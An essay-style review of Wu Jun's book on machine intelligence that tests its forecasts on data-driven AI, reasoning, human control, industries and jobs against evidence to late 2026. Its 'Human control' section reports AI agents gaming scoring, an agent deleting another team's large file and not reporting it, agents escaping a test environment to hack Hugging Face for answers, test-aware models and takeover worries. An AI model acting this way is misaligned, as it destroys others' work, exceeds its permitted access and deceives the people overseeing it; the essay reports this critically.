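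Wu's claim still holds despite this, if it is read with his qualifications. But correlations can fail even when they are used only for prediction, as they did in Google Flu Trends.

In 2009 Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described a system for estimating flu from web searches. They compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's records of visits to doctors and kept the 45 that matched best. On data they had held back, the system's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures and were ready a week or two sooner.

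Google Flu Trends then missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in spring. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached more than double the CDC's. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues worked out in 2014 that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared it with a crude alternative, which projected the current figure from the CDC's own numbers of a few weeks earlier:

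| Method | Average error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from old CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

Lazer's team blamed "big data hubris", the assumption that big data can replace ordinary data collection. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by accident or because, like those about high school basketball, they peaked in winter along with the flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches, so the same amount of illness could produce more queries. The model could not distinguish searches by sick people from searches by people who had read about the flu in the news. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015, a year before Wu's book appeared.

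But the last row of the table partly supports Wu. The searches contained useful information, and adding them to the official figures gave the best estimate. Pan cites Lazer's paper for much the same lesson, the need to combine several sources.

Many decisions also require only a good prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued this in 2015 with an example about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Weather forecasting has since moved in Wu's direction. In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a model that learned from 39 years of past weather. It beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, even though it was not given the equations of the atmosphere. However, its training data came from a reconstruction of past weather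 that used those equations to fill the gaps between observations.

So there is no general verdict. A fair test of any particular system would be to compare its prediction about an untried change with the result of a randomised trial of that change. The trial has to be new because a language model's training text contains many reports of experiments, and a correct answer that aspirin relieves headaches may only repeat them.

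### Data or reasoning

Wu writes in the preface that machines acquire intelligence differently from people, through big data and clever algorithms rather than logical reasoning. A mathematical proof is a good test of this claim because it has to consist entirely of logical reasoning.

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. By 19 October the proof also existed in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published both versions a week later, as it recounts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

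Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier steps, so an argument that merely sounds like mathematics fails. The models therefore produced logical reasoning by the strictest standard available, and they can't have copied a finished proof, because none existed yet.

Wu could reasonably reply that he was describing how machines *get* their intelligence, and these models learned from text and further training, not from hand-written rules for tackling problems about waves. The preface is right about that, but it is wrong if it means that machines do without reasoning once they have learned. A program with hand-written rules did the checking, so the "bird-flight school" also contributed to the result.

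Comparisons between models suggest that learning to reason adds something beyond absorbing patterns in text. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, has it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI used this second stage to train o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss reflects only the first stage. 机器之心 sets OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

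| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other model in this table but ranks third, so predicting text is not all that matters. Three successive Claude models show the same thing, rising from 130 to 140.5 with no change in loss.

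The pace of progress supports a similar conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. In a late-2026 comment in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models arrived. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. He suspects this later speedup had the same cause, while others attribute it to AI's help with programming.

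Reinforcement learning is also a data-driven method and resembles AlphaGo Zero's practice against itself, so Wu could count it as support for his argument. But it taught the models to reason, and according to the preface, machines succeed without reasoning.

It is less clear how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning, or cutting it short, and checking whether the answer changed. On some tasks it usually did, and on others it mostly stayed the same. We would learn a lot more from repeating the experiment on current models, with new problems as hard as local smoothing.

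### Human control

Wu's reassurance about control depends on his claim that AlphaGo's "soul" is the program computer scientists wrote for it. This is hard to reconcile with his account, in the same preface, of how AlphaGo learned to judge positions. People wrote the program that did the training, but they didn't write what it learned, so the reassurance becomes weaker the more Wu is right about learning from data.

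Engineers can find and delete a bad rule they wrote, but a trained model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers, and its training may have rewarded something its designers didn't intend. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures one result of this, which is how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat at ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, in which each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

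OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The article also reports that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, although no scientist had instructed them to do so.

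Cheating on a task is still a long way from controlling people, and these figures don't measure the danger of AI doing that. Some of the people who know the technology best worry about it. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported that the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. These are judgements, and informed people disagree with them, but neither man fits Wu's description of the fearful as people who don't understand machine intelligence.

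Wu's best defence is that people still decide what to build, how to train it and where to deploy it. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers' choices make a great difference. Anthropic also showed that a company can slow down when, according to 机器之心, it postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Wu's related claim that the makers of intelligent machines can control other people is also a serious warning, and it would hold even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted.

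But this reply holds only if people can stop, and Wu writes in his own preface that nobody can stop technology from developing. It also requires people to know what they are releasing. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. OpenAI has found that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human monitor to read.

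Stronger evidence would come from outsiders who can examine unreleased models and correctly predict how each will behave in situations it can't recognise as tests; more cheating scores won't settle the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside the company. If the outsiders' predictions keep failing, very little support will remain for Wu's confidence.

### Wu on ChatGPT and later models

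Wu gave a livestreamed talk about ChatGPT on 3 April 2023, about four months after its release. 21CTO (*Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*) and Programmer DD (*Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are*) published condensed English versions. Wu traced ChatGPT back to the language model that Jelinek's group at IBM developed in the 1970s, and said deep learning and enormous computing power had extended the idea. He said one of his own early models had taken 20 servers three months to train. He said ChatGPT had around 200 billion adjustable values.

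All of this agrees with the book. ChatGPT was arguably the best evidence yet for Wu's thesis, since it came from his own field and got its abilities from text and computing on a scale that he had said would matter. Oddly, he told his audience it wasn't a revolution. In the preface he had described AlphaGo as old algorithms running on many more machines and announced a new era on that basis, and ChatGPT fits the description at least as well.

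He also said that Americans had largely stopped talking about ChatGPT and that the Chinese excitement resembled earlier crazes for blockchain and the metaverse. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, less than three weeks earlier. Wu was more accurate about who would profit at first, naming the suppliers of computing power.

Later AI does not support his account of what the models could do. He said computers wrote poems by recombining pieces of classical verse according to probability, and he thought this method suited fixed forms such as poems and reports. He expected it to threaten repetitive writing jobs, while people who create original knowledge would remain indispensable. Three and a half years later, a descendant of the models he was describing produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is original knowledge.

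The talk's practical advice also departs from the book's. In the book, Wu urged readers to join the 2%. In the 2023 talk, he told most people to stick to their own work and not to chase opportunities in ChatGPT. By his Hainan lecture in July 2026, he was again encouraging people to use AI.

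## How the forecasts for industries and jobs have fared

Wu sums up his view of industry in a formula: existing industry + intelligent technology = new industry. In the second edition's chapter summary, he adds that some industries will be new, but most of the change will happen inside old ones, and trades that have lasted hundreds or even thousands of years will survive and do better. The Taiwanese edition's blurb has the same formula and names the same industries, so if its date of November 2016 is right, this part of the forecast wasn't added in 2020.

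Old industries have survived, as Wu predicted, but the prediction would have failed only if an industry such as farming or medicine had disappeared. He also seldom gives dates or numbers, so the tests of success below are not his.

| Forecast | Edition or blurb | What would count as success | Evidence of 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a utility, like water and electricity | Second edition, chapter summary | Most users rent it from specialist suppliers | Companies rent models from a few laboratories | Held |
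| Farming takes a new form | Taiwanese blurb; second edition | Farms act on predictions from data and save water, chemicals or work | Sprayers with cameras treat millions of acres | Partly held |
| Manufacturing takes a new form | Taiwanese blurb; second edition | Learned models change how factories run | Many larger Chinese factories use AI, but Tesla still needs production workers | Partly held |
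| Sport takes a new form | Taiwanese blurb; second edition | Teams play differently because of data | Basketball teams take far more long shots | Held |
| Machines diagnose illness | Second edition, preface | They match doctors in trials and hospitals use them | Strong results for breast screening | Held for some scans |
| Big data solves personalised cancer treatment | Second edition, publisher's description | Patients live longer on treatments that models helped design | A promising but small vaccine trial | Partly held |
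| Law takes a new form | Taiwanese blurb; second edition | AI does much legal work reliably | Use is growing, but lawyers keep filing invented citations | Partly held |
| Machines write news | Second edition, preface | Newspapers routinely print it | About 9% of new US newspaper articles | Held |
| Cars drive themselves | Taiwanese blurb; second edition, preface | They carry passengers safely on ordinary roads | Half a million rides a week, but a freeway ban in California | Partly held |

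The most accurate of these forecasts was that machine intelligence would become a utility. Wu wrote that specialist companies would supply it to everyone else, who should concentrate on how to use it. Businesses now pay for models by the amount of text the models process, much as they pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. Wu was less accurate about the supplier. He noted that most AI applications ran on Google's open-source code, but researchers were already moving to Facebook's PyTorch.

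A business can use AI without being transformed by it. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. China's industry ministry said in January 2026 that more than 30% of larger manufacturers used AI, though that figure leaves out small firms, which the US survey includes. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

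### Irrigation, basketball and Tesla

The Taiwanese blurb illustrates the formula with three equations, none of which works very well. The first is "agriculture + AI = drip irrigation", with Israel as the example. But kibbutz Hatzerim founded Netafim in 1965 to make a plastic dripper designed by Simcha Blass and his son. Computers later controlled the valves, which takes only a timer and a few rules. A page from CATAS, China's academy of tropical agriculture, puts Israeli farm exports at $2.17 billion for 2007 and says the country had become known as Europe's "winter kitchen". The page's tone is overexcited and some of its other figures are hard to believe, but it dates the success well before Wu's intelligence era.

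Data can improve irrigation by showing where plants need water. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence could help farmers water only the thirsty plants* describes software that analysed colour, thermal and infrared aerial images of a Napa Valley winery's vines. PBS's *Does AI Hold the Key to a New and Improved “Green Revolution”?* reports on greenhouses at Wageningen University in the Netherlands that ran an experiment in autonomous growing. In a 2018 trial there, Silke Hemming and colleagues had five teams grow cucumbers remotely with the help of algorithms, and one team beat experienced growers. Weedkiller sprayers would suit Wu's argument better than drip lines do. John Deere's newest sprayers use cameras to spray only where there are weeds, and the company says they covered more than five million acres in 2025 with about half the usual herbicide.

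The second equation is "sport + AI = Golden State Warriors", the basketball team that won 73 of its 82 games in 2015–16. The blurb omits that season's final, which the Warriors lost 4–3 to Cleveland after leading by three games to one. They had won the title the year before and won it again in 2017 and 2018. Harvard's *The Golden State Warriors*, a blog post from 2018, claims that everyone agrees data science was one ingredient of the team's success. But the blurb also credits data with producing Stephen Curry, whom the team drafted in 2009, a year before the owners who championed analytics bought it. In 2019–20, with Curry injured for most of the season, the team had the worst record in the league.

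The change across the whole sport is better evidence. In Next Big Idea Club's *How Data Science is Transforming the Game of Basketball*, NBA commissioner Adam Silver says analytics are part of virtually everything the league does. The average team attempted 24 three-point shots a game in 2015–16 and nearly 38 in 2024–25. Teams shoot more of them because a three-pointer that goes in 36% of the time is worth 1.08 points on average, while a two-pointer from middle distance that goes in 40% of the time is worth 0.8. Data did change how people play, though this depended more on counting than on machine intelligence.

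The third equation, "manufacturing + AI = Tesla", comes with the claim that Tesla never hires production-line workers. Tesla had 125,665 employees at the end of 2024, many of them in factories. Elon Musk tried to automate Model 3 assembly, but in April 2018 he called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". WRC's *马斯克:今年搞定L5级自动驾驶基本功能* (2020) reports that he expected Tesla's Shanghai factory to use more AI software and create more jobs.

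### Driving, medicine, law and news

In the same interview, Musk said that by the end of 2020 Tesla would finish the basic functions of "level 5" driving, in which a car can go anywhere without a human driver. Tesla missed that deadline, and when it opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the cars operated in only part of the city, with an employee on board to monitor them.

Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Wu admired, has done much better. It now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around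 highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Wu had written that Google's driverless cars worked largely because they had a record of the roads in advance, but such a record can't include a construction closure like this one.

In medicine, the best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each scan. In the second, software scored the scans first, and a single radiologist read most of those with low scores. The second group's scans needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the first.

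Hospitals still want more radiologists. Deena Mousa, in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025 and that average pay was $520,000, up 48% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued on a podcast summarised by the Chinese business site 笔记侠 (2026) that reading scans is only one task in the job, and that faster reading lets hospitals treat more patients, so they need more doctors. This is a vendor's view, and he offers no employment data. He also misstates Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast as a prediction that radiologists would be completely replaced within five years. Hinton said that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and he wrongly advised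 hospitals to stop training them.

The publisher's promise about cancer treatment looks premature. Moderna and Merck have tested a melanoma vaccine made separately for each patient, with an algorithm choosing which mutations to target. They reported in January 2026 that it had cut the risk of the cancer returning or killing the patient by about half over five years, but the trial had only 157 patients.

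Lawyers are using AI more, though not always well. Thomson Reuters found that 26% of legal organisations used generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. By late that year, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had made up, mostly citations. *后工作时代来临* (2026), an essay from the investment firm 经纬创投, argues that AI is taking over the searching and comparing that junior lawyers used to learn from. It retells a Wall Street Journal story about a London student who turned down Oxford for an apprenticeship at a law firm. It also cites a survey of 155 large British employers in which graduate hiring fell 8% and apprentice hiring rose 8%, but those employers come from many industries.

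The forecast for news writing is a clearer success, although early automated reporting didn't use the data-driven methods Wu had in mind. From 2014 the Associated Press published thousands of automated reports on company earnings, using rule-based software that filled in the numbers in templates written by people. Language models, which learn from data, have since fulfilled the forecast in the way Wu described. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and estimated that AI had written about 9% of them, wholly or in part. Editors rarely disclosed this to readers.

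### 5G, satellites and blockchain

The forecasts Wu added in 2020 are more specific and have been less accurate. He expected 5G base stations to stand 200–300 metres apart, close enough for most families to use them instead of home internet. He reasoned that a station covering a one-kilometre radius might serve 10,000 people. If the radius shrank to 100 metres, the area would fall by a factor of 100, so only 100 people would share the station and each could have 100 times the capacity.

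The arithmetic is right, but a phone company then needs at least 100 stations to cover the original circle, each with its own site, power and fibre. Wu mentions the hundredfold increase and points out that each station can be weaker, but he doesn't ask who would pay. Most phone companies avoided the expense by running 5G, often from existing towers, at around 2.6 or 3.5 gigahertz, frequencies that carry much further than the 28 gigahertz he expected. In China, which has more 5G stations than any other country, fixed broadband subscriptions rose from 449 million at the end of 2019 to 670 million five years later. Wu's idea has had some success in the United States, where about 15 million homes and businesses were getting their internet from a mobile network by the end of 2025. They are still a small minority, so the forecast has failed as he made it.

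Wu was harsher about satellites. Motorola's Iridium network of 66 satellites had gone bankrupt in 1999, and he wrote that anyone trying to cover the world with a similar network was going against the trend. He called a person's attitude to such schemes a test of scientific literacy. By the date of his preface, SpaceX had already launched its first batch of Starlink satellites. By its own count, Starlink had more than nine million customers by December 2025 and was gaining over 20,000 a day. Iridium, under new owners, has about 2.5 million.

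This forecast also failed, though part of Wu's engineering argument was sound. A satellite shares its capacity over a large area, so it can't replace ground stations in a crowded city, and Starlink depends on fibre where its signals come down. But Wu also wrote that links between satellites would be several orders of magnitude slower than links between base stations. Starlink's lasers carry up to 200 gigabits a second, which is comparable with a good fibre connection to a station. He also overlooked customers on farms, ships and aircraft, who often had no other usable connection.

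Wu's forecast for blockchain is harder to score, because he gives it the role of carrying signals around society's "super-intelligent organism", which nobody could check. Practical attempts at something similar have mostly gone badly. For example, Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking shipping containers, in early 2023 because too few companies had joined. Wu insisted that blockchain was more than virtual currency, but its biggest success since then has been stablecoins, a kind of virtual currency usually tied to the dollar, whose total value passed $300 billion in 2025.

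### Jobs

The second edition has a section on "the society that loses its jobs", and the blurb for the Taiwanese edition cites a World Economic Forum forecast that five million jobs would be lost by 2020. The forum's figure was a net loss across 15 large economies. One of them, the United States, gained more than eight million jobs between 2015 and 2019, before the pandemic disrupted employment.

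*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), provides better data on employment since ChatGPT's release. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The study ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared age groups within the same firms. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The drop occurred where people use AI to replace work, not where they use it to assist, which suggests that AI caused the drop, though interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain some of it.

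In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists and legal professionals, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero in every occupation, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

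These results can both be true. The Danish data stop in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and the study mainly follows people who already had jobs. A firm that keeps its staff but stops recruiting graduates would hardly show up in the data. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) found roughly this pattern in American survey data, with no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers but tentative signs that young people were having more trouble entering exposed occupations.

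Wu was probably right that AI would take jobs, but wrong about whose would go first. He writes in his preface that the future belongs to creative people, "including computer scientists", and not to those who use a skill for repetitive work. But in the ADP records, software developers aged 22 to 25 are among the worst affected, with employment down nearly 20% from its peak. Chatbots have been less of a threat to plumbers and nurses.

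Forecasts for the next decade are still very far apart. Kai-Fu Lee, who recommended the Taiwanese edition of Wu's book, once expected AI to take 40% of jobs. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that he now calls this "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents improved faster than he had predicted. Lee also runs an AI company. At the other extreme, IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has endorsed the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of about 5% in ten years. Acemoglu got there in 2024 by estimating that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those:

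0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

The estimate is a share of tasks, weighted by economic value, not a share of jobs. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and both numbers predate the agents that now finish a day's programming unaided, so the estimate looks too low.

Yao Wei and Jiang Qian, two Chinese scholars, argue that the two camps share a mistake. According to Zhang Zhiwei's (张志伟, 2026) summary of their 2025 paper, total employment may hold up while mid-level office jobs disappear and more people end up in insecure, low-skilled work. The extent of the harm would depend on taxes, public services and education. Their argument is theoretical, but it identifies a weakness in Wu's forecast, which treats technology as the only factor in who loses.

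### Half a century of upheaval, the 2% and privacy

According to the Taiwanese blurb, every technological revolution brings half a century of upheaval. Britain's industrial revolution fits this claim quite well. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, and that from 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Electricity fits less well, since American wages rose while factories were adopting it. If Wu's fifty years began with AlphaGo in 2016, they end in 2066, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

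Allen's figures, however, don't fit well with Wu's claim that people, companies and countries either join a revolution and become the first 2% or hesitate and are eliminated. British workers did badly for two generations, but far more than 2% of their grandchildren ended up better off.

Neither the preface nor the chapter summary gives a source for the 2% figure, and it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Two per cent of China's population is 28 million people, while 2% of the world's countries is about four. If joining means using AI, the share passed 2% long ago, and China alone had 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025. If it means ending up richer than the other 98%, exactly 2% will always manage it, however many readers follow Wu's advice.

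One version of Wu's promise can be tested: that people who take up the technology early earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, and found no meaningful gain in pay. There is no sign yet that ordinary employees get the reward Wu promised, but two years is a short time, and the study doesn't cover people who founded AI companies or bought Nvidia shares.

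Wu's forecast of a "society without privacy" is too absolute to be right, but much of what has happened since has moved in that direction. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, the DNA data of some 15 million customers became an asset for sale, as the privacy policy they had agreed to allowed. In May 2025, however, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million for transferring Europeans' data to China. Privacy laws have made some uses of personal data expensive, which Wu did not expect, but they haven't stopped companies from collecting it.
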